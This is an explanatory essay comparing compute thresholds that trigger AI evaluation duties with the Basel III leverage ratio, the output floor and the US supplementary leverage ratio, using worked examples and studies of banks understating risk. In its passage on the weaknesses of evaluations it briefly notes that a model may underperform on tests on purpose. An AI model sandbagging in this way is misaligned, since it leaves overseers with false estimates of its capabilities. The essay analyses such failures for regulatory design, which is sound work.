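# Compute thresholds beneath AI evaluation duties, compared with the Basel III leverage ratio

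## How a crude measure and a detailed assessment can be combined

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which a legal duty or presumption begins to apply to an AI model or its developer. Governments in the United States and the European Union have used such thresholds to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Developers of models above the threshold may have evaluation duties, which require them to test the model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, assess the risk and act on the result.

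Bank regulators have long used a similar pairing. Basel III, the set of international banking standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, bases the amount of shareholder funding a bank must have on the estimated risk of its assets. It backs this requirement with a much cruder one, the leverage ratio, which does not account for risk.

AI regulation and bank regulation both pair a crude measure that is easy to check with a detailed assessment that is hard to get right. The crude measure can be a gate, which decides whether the detailed rule applies at all, or a floor, which applies alongside the detailed rule so that the stricter of the two governs. The difference matters most when the detailed assessment is wrong, because a floor stays in force while a gate has no further effect once it has triggered the assessment.

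### Bank capital on one balance sheet

A bank funds its lending partly with money it owes to others, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. When borrowers default, the bank's assets shrink while its debts stay the same, so capital absorbs the loss. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind and consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept.

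Take an invented bank that owes €955 million and has €45 million of Tier 1 capital. Its assets look like this (the risk weights are invented too):

| Asset | Amount (€ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

A risk weight scales each asset by how risky it seems. The bank has €45 million of capital and €600 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 7.5%. The leverage ratio divides capital by exposure, which is the amount the bank has at stake before anyone judges how likely a loss is. Exposure includes some promises that are not yet assets, such as credit lines that customers have not drawn. This bank has made no such promises, so its exposure is €1,000 million and its leverage ratio is 4.5%.

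The name "leverage ratio" can mislead because the regulatory ratio falls as a bank borrows more. In ordinary finance, Gulija's *PRIMER* explains, leverage means using borrowed money to multiply the owner's return. Analysts usually measure it as debt divided by equity, here about 21, so it rises with borrowing.

Suppose the bank must have Tier 1 capital worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and 3% of its exposure, the Basel III minimums before any extra buffers. The first rule requires €36 million and the second €30 million, so the risk-weighted rule is binding, meaning it sets the higher requirement. If the bank then sets its own risk weights with a statistical model, and the model gives business loans a weight of 25%, risk-weighted assets fall to €300 million and the risk-weighted requirement to €18 million, although the loans are the same. The leverage requirement is still €30 million.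 If the business loans then lose €25 million, a bank with €18 million of capital becomes insolvent, while one with €30 million still has €5 million.

A backstop is a rule meant to hold when another rule is wrong or has been manipulated, and manipulation is the usual worry. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that banks game risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. GlobalCapital's *Leverage is in the eye of the beholder* supports a simple check for the same reason, since banks have more resources than their regulators, who cannot expect to catch every trick.

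Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, also made a case for simple rules that doesn't assume bad faith, in a 2012 speech called "The dog and the frisbee" (available from the Bank for International Settlements). A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that, similarly, an elaborate model of a bank's risks can do worse than a plain ratio when data are scarce and the worst losses are rare.

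A drawback of the leverage ratio is that cautious banks must hold the most capital relative to their risk. A bank that held only government bonds with a risk weight of 0% would need no capital under the risk-weighted rule but €30 million under the leverage ratio.

### Training compute and model evaluations

The crude measure in AI law is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For scale, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

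For a language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains that the 6 comes from adding the operations in two steps. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

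The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of its V4-Pro model. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. It was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting only the active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does the same. That gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

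The model's training compute is just short of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes high capability. Training on 35 trillion tokens would have put the model over it. Mistakenly counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which also exceeds the 10^26 reporting threshold in the former US Executive Order 14110.

The crude measure also involves some judgement. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%. Applied to the V4-Pro estimate, that margin gives a range of about 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. The guidelines also describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report the results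 of both methods, because a wide gap between them may reveal a false report.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. The Commission includes the compute a developer spends on generating private synthetic data, even for samples it discards. It excludes the compute that went into a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one (distillation). Much of a small model's ability can therefore come from compute that isn't counted in its total. Work after the main training run can also improve a model by more than the added compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main run.

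Training compute is useful because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. But it is only loosely linked to risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with the model's capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy.

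A model evaluation tests what a trained model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe for a particular capability or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A risk assessment goes further by estimating how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

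Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare AI with industries that work to explicit risk limits. US aviation guidance, for instance, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. They consider risk estimates for AI still highly unreliable, and they warn that a limit on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

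Evaluations also have weaknesses. It is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, companies may choose which tests to run, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer is much like a bank that uses its own risk model, because each supplies the estimate that determines its regulatory burden.

### Four combinations

Let C be the crude measure and T the threshold. Let R be the assessed risk, which may differ from the true risk. The detailed rule turns R into a requirement, f(R).

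A crude measure can serve as a gate, so that the requirements based on a detailed assessment apply only when the measure reaches a threshold, and no requirements apply below it. Heim and Koessler describe compute in this way when they call it an "initial filter". They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess systemic risks. A gate avoids the expense of evaluating the many small models.

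With a **floor**, the requirement is max(f(R), g(C)), where g(C) depends only on the crude measure. The leverage ratio has this form. A floor works well in banking because both rules produce an amount of capital in euros, so the stricter rule is the one that requires more capital. AI has no such common unit. Mehta makes a related point about audit, that capability is not a balance-sheet quantity and there is no accounting identity to check it against.

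The two can be combined through a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with compute at or above the threshold is subject to the evaluation duty unless its developer shows that the risk is low, so the threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations works broadly like this.

With **alternative triggers**, the duty applies if training compute (C) is at or above the threshold (T) or if assessed risk (R) is high. A statute can mix the forms, as the EU AI Act does by providing that the Commission may also designate a model on other grounds.

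### Two ways of being wrong

The four can be compared on an illustrative scale of safeguards from 0 (none) to 4 (the strictest). The detailed rule requires level 1 when assessed risk is low and level 4 when it is high. The floor g(C) requires level 2 at or above the threshold T, set at 10^25 FLOP, and level 0 below it. Under the presumption and the alternative triggers, the duty is a fixed package at level 3.

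Model A took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It has a dangerous capability, but the evaluators miss it and report a low risk. Model B is just as dangerous, and a competent evaluation would show it. But its developer distilled it from a much larger model, so its recorded compute is only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That count may fully comply with the rules and still understate the risk. Both models should have level 4 safeguards.

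| Combination | Model A: assessment wrongly low | Model B: compute wrongly low |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
| Floor | 2 | 4 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 0, once rebutted | 0 |
| Alternative triggers | 3 | 3, if someone evaluates it |

The compute threshold fails as a gate for both models. Model A exceeds it but gets the wrong result from its assessment, and Model B falls below it and is never assessed. Treating the threshold as a rebuttable presumption works no better for Model B and works worse for Model A, because the developer can use the faulty evaluation as evidence that the duty should not apply. A regulator that runs its own tests or sets a high standard of proof might reject that rebuttal.

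The floor fully covers Model B, because the detailed rule applies to models of every size. It only partly covers Model A. Level 2 is better than level 1, but it is all the floor requires, and it is well below what the danger warrants.

In the table, Model A gets level 3 under alternative triggers only because the duty is a fixed package. Evaluation duties are rarely fixed in this way, since they require the developer to assess the risk and act on what it finds. If f(R) replaces the fixed package, Model A drops back to level 1. Only requirements whose content does not depend on the assessment are safe from its errors, however many triggers the law provides.

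Model B raises a different difficulty, because both combinations that catch it require someone to evaluate a model that the crude measure doesn't flag. The threshold was meant to avoid that expense. The problem may also grow. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute costs money, so developers have a strong incentive to get the same results with less of it even where no law applies.

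If both errors affect the same model, none of the four helps much: the floor and the detailed rule together give level 1, and the others give nothing. The ranking also changes for a large model that is harmless. The presumption then gives the best result, because an accurate evaluation lifts the duty, while the floor holds the developer to level 2 for no benefit. A legislator who worries more about needless burdens than about faulty evaluations has a good reason to prefer the presumption.

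Almost no published work compares compute thresholds with the leverage ratio, so the comparison here is based on the cases themselves. Mehta comes closest, matching six Basel III mechanisms with counterparts in AI governance, but the leverage ratio is not one of the six. The proposal instead uses compute in a risk-weighted measure, which multiplies a model's training compute by a score between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and another for its reach. If Model A, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, received an autonomy score of 0.8 and a mistaken reach score of 0.01, its weighted compute would be only 4 × 10^23 FLOP. To guard against such errors, Mehta sets a small minimum on the reach score of highly capable models and provides standard tables for assigning the scores. These safeguards limit the weights, whereas a leverage ratio for AI would attach a requirement to the unweighted 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

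## The Basel III leverage ratio beneath risk-weighted capital

The leverage ratio is the standard example of a floor, and international regulators adopted it after more detailed rules had worked badly. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes standards for national governments to turn into law. It had spent years making capital requirements more sensitive to risk. By the mid-2000s, it was letting large banks estimate their own risk weights. In the financial crisis, many assets with very low weights turned out to be dangerous.

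### Why large banks set their own risk weights

The first Basel accord, in 1988, had only a handful of risk weights, including 0% for cash, 50% for a loan secured on a home and 100% for a personal loan. A bank needed capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Within a category, a loan to a reliable customer required as much capital as a loan to an unreliable one who paid more interest, so safe lending was less attractive than it should have been. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Haselmann and Vig, 2015) describes this as a penalty on holding very safe assets.

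Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, tied capital more closely to risk. According to *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013), regulators wanted to leave less room for arbitrage, in which banks pick assets whose weights are low for their true risk. They also expected banks to model their loans better and talk to their supervisors more. The Committee's goals included lower capital requirements, which served as an inducement to banks.

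A bank could stay with the standardised approach, under which regulators set the risk weights, partly by reference to credit ratings, or apply to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. An IRB bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default and enters it into the Committee's formula, which produces the risk weight. In the advanced version of IRB, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

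Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*, give the formula for a loan with one year to run:

capital per euro lent = LGD × Φ[ (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ]

PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ measures how strongly borrowers get into trouble together, and the bank calculates it from PD under the Committee's rules. The part after LGD is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The bank therefore needs enough capital to cover its losses in such a year.

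If a bank estimates a PD of 1% for a loan with an LGD of 45%, the formula requires capital of 6.3% of the loan, including the losses expected in a normal year. If the bank estimates a PD of 0.5%, the requirement is 4.4%. Dividing by the 8% capital ratio gives risk weights of about 79% and 55%. The lower estimate reduces the required capital by 30%, and a supervisor would struggle to prove it wrong because the two estimates differ by only five defaults a year among 1,000 borrowers.

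The problem is worse for the safest loans, because banks have hardly any defaults to learn from. In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee conceded that banks cannot model such loans reliably, and that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when those weights determine how much capital they must hold.

### Where the two requirements cross

Basel III kept the models and put a second requirement beside the first:

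Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 6%

Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure ≥ 3%

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* standard sets the 6% minimum, along with minimums for narrower and broader definitions of capital. The Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard sets the 3% minimum and gives two reasons for it. The minimum is meant to limit borrowing, so that banks do not all have to shed assets at once in a downturn, and to reinforce the risk-weighted rules with a "simple, non-risk-based 'backstop' measure".

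Exposure has four parts: ordinary assets, derivatives, lending and borrowing against securities, and commitments that are not yet on the balance sheet. It generally follows accounting values. Banks may not subtract collateral, guarantees or their own liabilities from it.

The leverage ratio still has some complications. For derivatives, a bank adds the cost of replacing the contracts today to an estimate of how much that cost could grow, then multiplies the sum by 1.4. The standard also warns supervisors about transactions that shrink measured exposure without reducing the underlying leverage, such as structures that move assets off the balance sheet. In exceptional circumstances, a country may temporarily exclude banks' central bank reserves from the exposure measure, but it must then raise the minimum ratio to compensate.

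Basel III requires banks to hold Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. A capital conservation buffer of 2.5% raises this to 8.5% for a bank that wants to pay dividends freely. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating, but it must limit its payouts.

The bank in the earlier example has exposures of €1,000 million and risk-weighted assets of €600 million, an average risk weight of 60%. The buffer raises its risk-weighted requirement from €36 million to €51 million. When the bank's model reduces risk-weighted assets to €300 million, that requirement falls to €25.5 million, and the leverage requirement of €30 million becomes binding.

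| Average risk weight | Risk-weighted requirement (€ million) | Leverage requirement (€ million) | Capital the bank needs (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51.0 | 30 | 51.0 |
| 45% | 38.3 | 30 | 38.3 |
| 35.3% | 30.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 25.5 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 15% | 12.8 | 30 | 30.0 |

A bank needs the same amount of capital under the 8.5% risk-weighted requirement and the 3% leverage ratio when its average risk weight is about 35% (3% ÷ 8.5%). Above that weight, the leverage ratio doesn't affect how much capital the bank needs.

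The floor therefore gives only partial protection against a bad model. In the example, the model change removes €25.5 million of required capital, and the leverage ratio restores €4.5 million. If the true average risk weight was 60%, the bank is still €21 million short of what a correct assessment would require. A higher ratio would restore more, but it would also bind more banks whose assets are safe.

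Basel III adds a surcharge to the risk-weighted capital requirement for global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. With that surcharge in place, a leverage minimum of 3% would have mattered less at the banks regulators worried about most. A bank with a 2% surcharge needs capital equal to 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so a 3% leverage ratio would be binding only if its average risk weight were below 29%. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio requirements for global systemically important banks* therefore adds a leverage buffer equal to half the surcharge. This bank then needs a leverage ratio of 4%, which is binding if its average risk weight is below 38%.

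The leverage buffer also works by limiting payouts. A bank with a 1% surcharge needs a leverage ratio above 3.5% to avoid these limits, and must keep all its earnings if its ratio is between 3% and 3.125%.

Most large banks are well above these levels. According to the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024*, the average leverage ratio was 6.2% among large international banks and 6.0% among the systemically important ones. The leverage ratio can still be stricter than the risk-weighted rule for a bank with plenty of capital and mostly low-weighted assets, as it was for some large US banks under a tougher national version.

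### The output floor

The Committee added another floor in 2017, the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates the total twice, once with its models and once with the regulators' standard weights. It must then use the larger of two figures:

risk-weighted assets = max(total from the bank's models, 72.5% × total from the standard weights)

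In the Committee's example, a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standardised approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. Models can therefore lower a bank's risk-weighted assets by at most 27.5% compared with the standardised approach.

Under the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements*, the floor rises from 65% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 72.5% in 2028, a year later than the Committee first planned. During the phase-in, national supervisors may cap the increase at 25% of what the bank's models produce. For the bank in the Committee's example, the cap would be 95.

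For the bank that cut its risk-weighted assets from €600 million to €300 million, the output floor requires more capital than the leverage ratio does. If the standard weights still give €600 million, the full floor raises risk-weighted assets to €435 million and required capital to €37 million. The leverage ratio alone would require €30 million.

But the output floor works only if the standard weights are roughly right. Suppose the regulators have misjudged the same assets, and their weights also give €300 million. The output floor is then €217.5 million and has no effect, while the leverage requirement is still €30 million. The leverage ratio is cruder, but unlike the output floor, it still works when banks and regulators make the same mistake.

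The leverage ratio also adds less to a bank's capital requirement as the risk-weighted requirement gets stricter. In the Committee's monitoring exercise, the final Basel III rules raise Tier 1 requirements by 1.3% overall for banks outside the large international group. The risk-weighted part rises by 4.7%, mostly because of the output floor, but a 3.5% fall in the part due to the leverage ratio offsets most of that.

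The 2017 reforms also stopped banks from using the advanced version of IRB for loans to other banks or to companies in groups with revenues above €500 million. Banks can no longer use any version of IRB for shares, or use their own models for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, fines and failed systems. The Committee chose rules it could check for these assets and risks, even though the banks' estimates might have been more accurate.

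### How a floor changes what banks report and lend

The leverage ratio can limit the damage from a bad risk estimate. Blum (2008) argues in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* that the ratio can also make banks report their risks more honestly.

In Blum's model, a bank's required capital depends on the risk it reports, and supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. Shareholders can lose only what they have put in, and depositors or the state bear any further losses, so a bank with little capital has an incentive to take risks. The leverage ratio reduces this incentive by requiring a minimum amount of capital that does not depend on reported risk. The extra capital also gives the supervisor something to take away if it later catches the bank lying.

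A much simpler calculation illustrates the incentive. Suppose the bank must hold €51 million of capital if it reports its risk honestly and €25.5 million if it understates it, and capital costs 4 percentage points a year more than deposits. Without a leverage ratio, lying saves 4% of €25.5 million, or about €1 million a year. The worst penalty is losing the €25.5 million of capital, so lying pays if the chance of getting caught is below 4% a year. With a 3% leverage ratio, the bank must hold at least €30 million, so lying saves only €0.84 million a year, puts €30 million at risk, and pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 2.8%. With a 4% leverage ratio, that chance must be below 1.1%.

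A modest floor therefore reduces the policing that supervisors have to do but does not replace it. The effect is strongest for banks whose honest requirement is close to the floor. A bank with an honest requirement of €30 million or less gains nothing by understating its risk, since it needs €30 million in capital either way.

The main objection comes from the same fact. If a safe bank needs €30 million of capital either way, it may as well take more risk. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2014), in *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?*, model the effects of this incentive in a competitive banking system with two kinds of loan. In an earlier version of their model, from 2011, low-risk loans need capital of about 1% under the IRB formula and high-risk loans about 11%. With no leverage ratio, banks specialise in one kind or the other.

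A 3% leverage ratio triples the capital needed by a bank that specializes in low-risk loans. The bank can respond by adding high-risk loans, which require no extra capital until they make up a fifth of its portfolio, when the risk-weighted rule also requires 3%. Other banks replace some high-risk loans with low-risk ones. In the calibrated model, interest rates and total bank capital barely change, but loans are distributed differently across banks, and the banks become more alike.

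Whether this is dangerous depends on which estimate is wrong. Banks in the model expect about 0.05% of low-risk loans to default. If the true rate is higher but still below about 17%, the leverage ratio reduces the number of bank failures, because the banks holding these loans have more capital and a wider mix of assets. Above that level, it increases failures, because more banks hold the bad loans. A 17% default rate is high for a supposedly safe loan, but Kiema and Jokivuolle point out that in 2009 the rating agency S&P expected 30% of the subprime mortgages issued in 2006 to default.

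High-risk loans leave much less room for error. Their expected default rate is 3.8%, and the 3% leverage ratio starts to increase failures once the true rate passes about 4.8%.

Kiema and Jokivuolle suggest that something similar may have happened in the United States before the crisis. The country still used Basel I's crude risk weights, which worked rather like a leverage ratio, while markets expected leading banks to hold capital in line with their internal risk models. That combination may have spread seemingly safe mortgage assets across more banks than in Europe. The suggestion is speculative because they apply the model to the episode without testing it on data from US banks.

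They argue against a low floor more than against floors in general. In the 2011 version, a leverage ratio of about 11% greatly reduces bank failures when low-risk loans go wrong and does no harm when high-risk loans go wrong. The 2014 paper concludes that the ratio should be significantly higher than 3%. However, a high ratio requires banks to hold more capital in total, and borrowers with low-risk projects pay more for loans.

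All of this, like the calculation about lying, assumes that capital costs a bank more than deposits. Some economists, including Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, argue that regulators and banks exaggerate the difference. A bank with more capital is safer, they say, so it can borrow more cheaply. If these economists are right, the leverage ratio burdens safe banks less and gives them less reason to take more risk. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, accept that a bank bound by the ratio may take more risk, but calculate that the extra capital should more than offset the added risk.

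### Evidence that banks' models understated risk

A backstop is worth having only if the main rule fails often or badly enough. The most direct test is what happened to risk weights when banks started using their own models.

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which won approval for IRB between 2007 and 2010. They compared each bank's average risk weight before and after approval, controlling for bank size, loan volume, economic growth and changes that affected all banks in a given year. The average weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 51.5% to 48.6% for a typical bank. That was enough to raise its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

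A lower risk weight is not in itself evidence of cheating. Banks may have moved into safer assets, as the new rules encouraged, or the models may have corrected weights that were too high under Basel I. The models could also have contained honest mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, Mariathasan and Merrouche looked at where risk weights fell most. Honest mistakes should not depend much on who is checking, but the fall was larger in countries where each supervisor had many IRB banks to watch, and smaller where external audit was strong. It was also larger at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain.

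Among banks that failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those that had not adopted IRB, as one would expect. It did not rise at IRB banks, and it fell at those that were weakly capitalised.

The case for manipulation is good but indirect. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for different types of loan, their sample shrank to 148 annual observations and the average effect was no longer statistically significant, although the effect for weakly capitalised banks still was. Risk weights also did not fall more at banks approved for the advanced version of IRB, even though that version leaves more to the bank's judgement and so should offer more scope for manipulation.

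The German evidence is stronger because it compares banks' predictions with how the loans performed. Haselmann and Vig, with Markus Behn, used the German central bank's records of individual loans from 2007, when Basel II was introduced, to 2012. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so the same bank often had some loans under IRB and others still under the standardised approach. The IRB loans had lower reported default probabilities and lower risk weights, but they defaulted more often and lost more money.

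Banks also charged higher interest on the IRB loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. The pattern held in every year of the study. It held even for loans to the same company in the same year, so differences between borrowers cannot easily explain it.

In a working paper of the same title, Behn, Haselmann and Vig report that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues add that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Capital requirements fell for the banks that adopted IRB, and their lending grew by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Only large banks could afford to comply, so the detailed rule favoured the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

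Regulators have also asked several banks to assess the same portfolio, so that any difference in the results must come from the models. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite a 2010 exercise by Britain's Financial Services Authority, in which capital requirements varied widely, and a 2013 Basel Committee study, which traced much of the variation in market risk weights to the banks' modelling choices. By 2017 the Committee had called the variation in risk-weighted assets across banks unacceptably wide. These comparisons show that some of the models are wrong, but not which ones or whether anyone meant to mislead.

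The average fall in risk weights that Mariathasan and Merrouche found was too small to trigger either floor. A bank with €1,000 million of exposures and an average weight of 48.6% needs €41 million under the risk-weighted rule, well above the leverage requirement of €30 million. If the standard weights averaged 51.5%, the output floor would be 37.3%, also well below the bank's 48.6%.

The German errors can have a larger effect on capital. If the true default probability is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%, the formula cuts the requirement for that loan by 30%. An understatement of that size across a whole bank would just reach the output floor, assuming an accurate model would have matched the standard weights. At a bank with an accurate average weight of 60%, the risk-weighted requirement would still be above the leverage ratio requirement. The 3% minimum protects against extreme understatement,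 or against ordinary understatement at banks whose weights were already low.

### Which ratio predicts failure

Risk weights may contain useful information even if banks manipulate them. Suppose a bank sells €200 million of government bonds weighted at 0% and uses the money to make business loans weighted at 100%. The bank is now riskier, and its risk-weighted capital requirement rises by €17 million, but its leverage requirement does not change.

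In an earlier version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) tested whether the risk-weighted capital ratio or the leverage ratio better predicted bank failure between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio did better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. For banks outside Basel II, the two ratios did about equally well.

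This partly supports Haldane's argument that simple rules do better when the worst losses are rare and data are scarce. It also counts against critics who would abandon risk weights. Hellwig, for example, has proposed replacing them with a plain capital requirement of perhaps 20% to 30% of total assets. Haselmann and Vig also favour simpler rules, because they think more complexity is unlikely to make the system more stable. But if the risk-weighted ratio is the better guide in ordinary times, a supervisor who watched only the leverage ratio would miss some banks that were getting into trouble.

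Banks can also manipulate the leverage ratio. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite work by Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven, who found that banks tended to overvalue assets linked to real estate, such as mortgage-backed securities. Overvaluing an asset inflates a bank's reported capital as well as its reported exposure. A bank that reports assets of €1,000 million and capital of €30 million just meets the 3% minimum. If the assets are really worth €980 million, its capital is €10 million and its true leverage ratio is about 1%.

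## The US supplementary leverage ratio when it became the binding rule

US regulators set the leverage ratio for their largest banks well above the Basel III minimum. Although intended as a backstop, by the early 2020s it was often stricter than the risk-weighted requirement, and so was the binding rule. That made low-risk business expensive for these banks compared with riskier business. In 2025 the regulators lowered the requirement, although two Federal Reserve governors objected that the change would weaken protection at the largest banks.

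### A higher ratio for the largest banks

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) write the capital rules for large US banks. Before Basel III, they already had a leverage ratio that compares Tier 1 capital with a bank's average total assets. In 2013 they added the Basel III version, with its broader exposure measure and 3% minimum, and called it the supplementary leverage ratio.

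A large US bank is usually a group of companies in which a holding company owns one or more insured banks, which take deposits and make loans, and a broker-dealer, which trades securities. In 2014 the agencies set an enhanced supplementary leverage ratio for the groups that matter most to the world's financial system, of which the United States now has eight. The holding company needed a ratio above 5% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. Its insured banks needed 6% to count as "well capitalized", which spares them restrictions on their activities.

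These levels made it hard for the ratio to act as a backstop. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), which later lowered them, puts the eight holding companies' average Tier 1 capital requirement at 12.3% of risk-weighted assets. A 5% leverage ratio therefore binds if a group's average risk weight is below about 41% (5% ÷ 12.3%).

The insured banks have a lower risk-weighted requirement than their holding companies, because the systemic surcharge and the stress-test buffer apply only to the holding companies. With the standard requirement of 8.5%, a 6% leverage ratio binds when the average risk weight is below about 71%.

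### How safe assets made the ratio bind

The supply of very safe assets grew quickly after 2014. From 2014 to 2024, the stock of Treasury securities, which are US government bonds, rose from $12.5 trillion to $28.1 trillion. US banks' holdings of Treasuries grew even faster, by 264%, and rose from 3.0% to 6.8% of the banks' assets. Reserves, the deposits that banks keep at the Federal Reserve, also grew, because the Federal Reserve creates them when it buys bonds. One bank can pass reserves to another, but the banking system as a whole cannot easily get rid of them.

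Treasuries and reserves have a risk weight of 0% but count in full towards exposure. Between 2015 and 2024, the eight groups' total assets rose from $10.5 trillion to $15.5 trillion, while their risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 58% of total assets to about 45%. Exposure is larger than total assets, so 45% of assets is roughly 40% of exposure, which is just low enough for a 5% leverage ratio to bind.

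The agencies estimate that from the second quarter of 2021 to the end of 2024, the supplementary ratio was the binding Tier 1 requirement 60% of the time, on average, at seven of the eight groups, and 87% of the time at the groups' main insured banks. The agencies had not raised the required ratio in those years, but it became stricter in effect because banks' assets had changed.

If a bank bound by a 5% leverage ratio buys $100 million of Treasuries, it needs another $5 million of capital. If its shareholders expect a 10% return, the Treasuries must earn $500,000 a year after funding costs, or 0.5% of their value, which is a lot for trading in government bonds. Replacing the Treasuries with business loans would bring in more income without requiring more capital. Kiema and Jokivuolle predicted this shift towards riskier assets.

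This complaint dates back to at least 1987, when Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that capital standards that treated all assets alike had encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe, liquid ones. Choi and colleagues quote him in a New York Fed staff report.

### Evidence that banks shifted towards risk

Researchers have looked for this shift in the repo market, where a dealer borrows cash against securities and agrees to buy them back later, often the next day. Repo borrowing adds to exposure whether the securities are Treasuries or shares. In *Do Higher Capital Standards Always Reduce Bank Risk?*, Allahrakha, Cetina and Munyan (2016) studied triparty repo, in which a clearing bank handles the cash and securities for both sides. They compared broker-dealers owned by bank holding companies with independent ones after 2012, when regulators proposed the supplementary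 ratio.

The bank-owned dealers borrowed less in total, but Allahrakha and colleagues found that they backed a larger share of their borrowing with riskier collateral. This would be expected if the ratio made dealers cut their least profitable business first. The dealers did not necessarily become riskier overall, since they also had less debt. Other post-crisis rules applied to bank-owned dealers but not to independent ones, so the ratio may not explain the whole difference.

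The European evidence is more reassuring. Acosta Smith and colleagues tested their model on a large sample of EU banks and found that banks bound by a leverage ratio took more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset it. *The Impact of the Basel III Leverage Ratio on Risk-Taking*, an earlier article by the same economists (Grill, Lang and Smith, 2015), also found only a limited increase in risk.

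A Bank of England working paper, *Leverage ratio and risk-taking* (2023), found that banks subject to Britain's leverage ratio did not increase the risk of their assets compared with other banks after the rule was introduced, and that they slightly reduced their leverage. The cost of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to the other banks, which suggests that investors thought they had become safer.

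These studies measure different things. A bank can move into riskier repo without making its whole balance sheet riskier, and a bank with riskier assets can still be less likely to fail if it has more capital. The argument that a binding leverage ratio makes banks cut back certain services is therefore stronger than the argument that it makes them fail.

Some banks cut those services even when the ratio does not bind them. *Not bound, but still relevant* (Neamtu and Vo) attributes this to how banks allocate capital internally. A bank may have plenty of capital overall and still charge its repo desk for the capital the leverage ratio would require. Lowering the required ratio until it stops binding may therefore not remove all its side effects.

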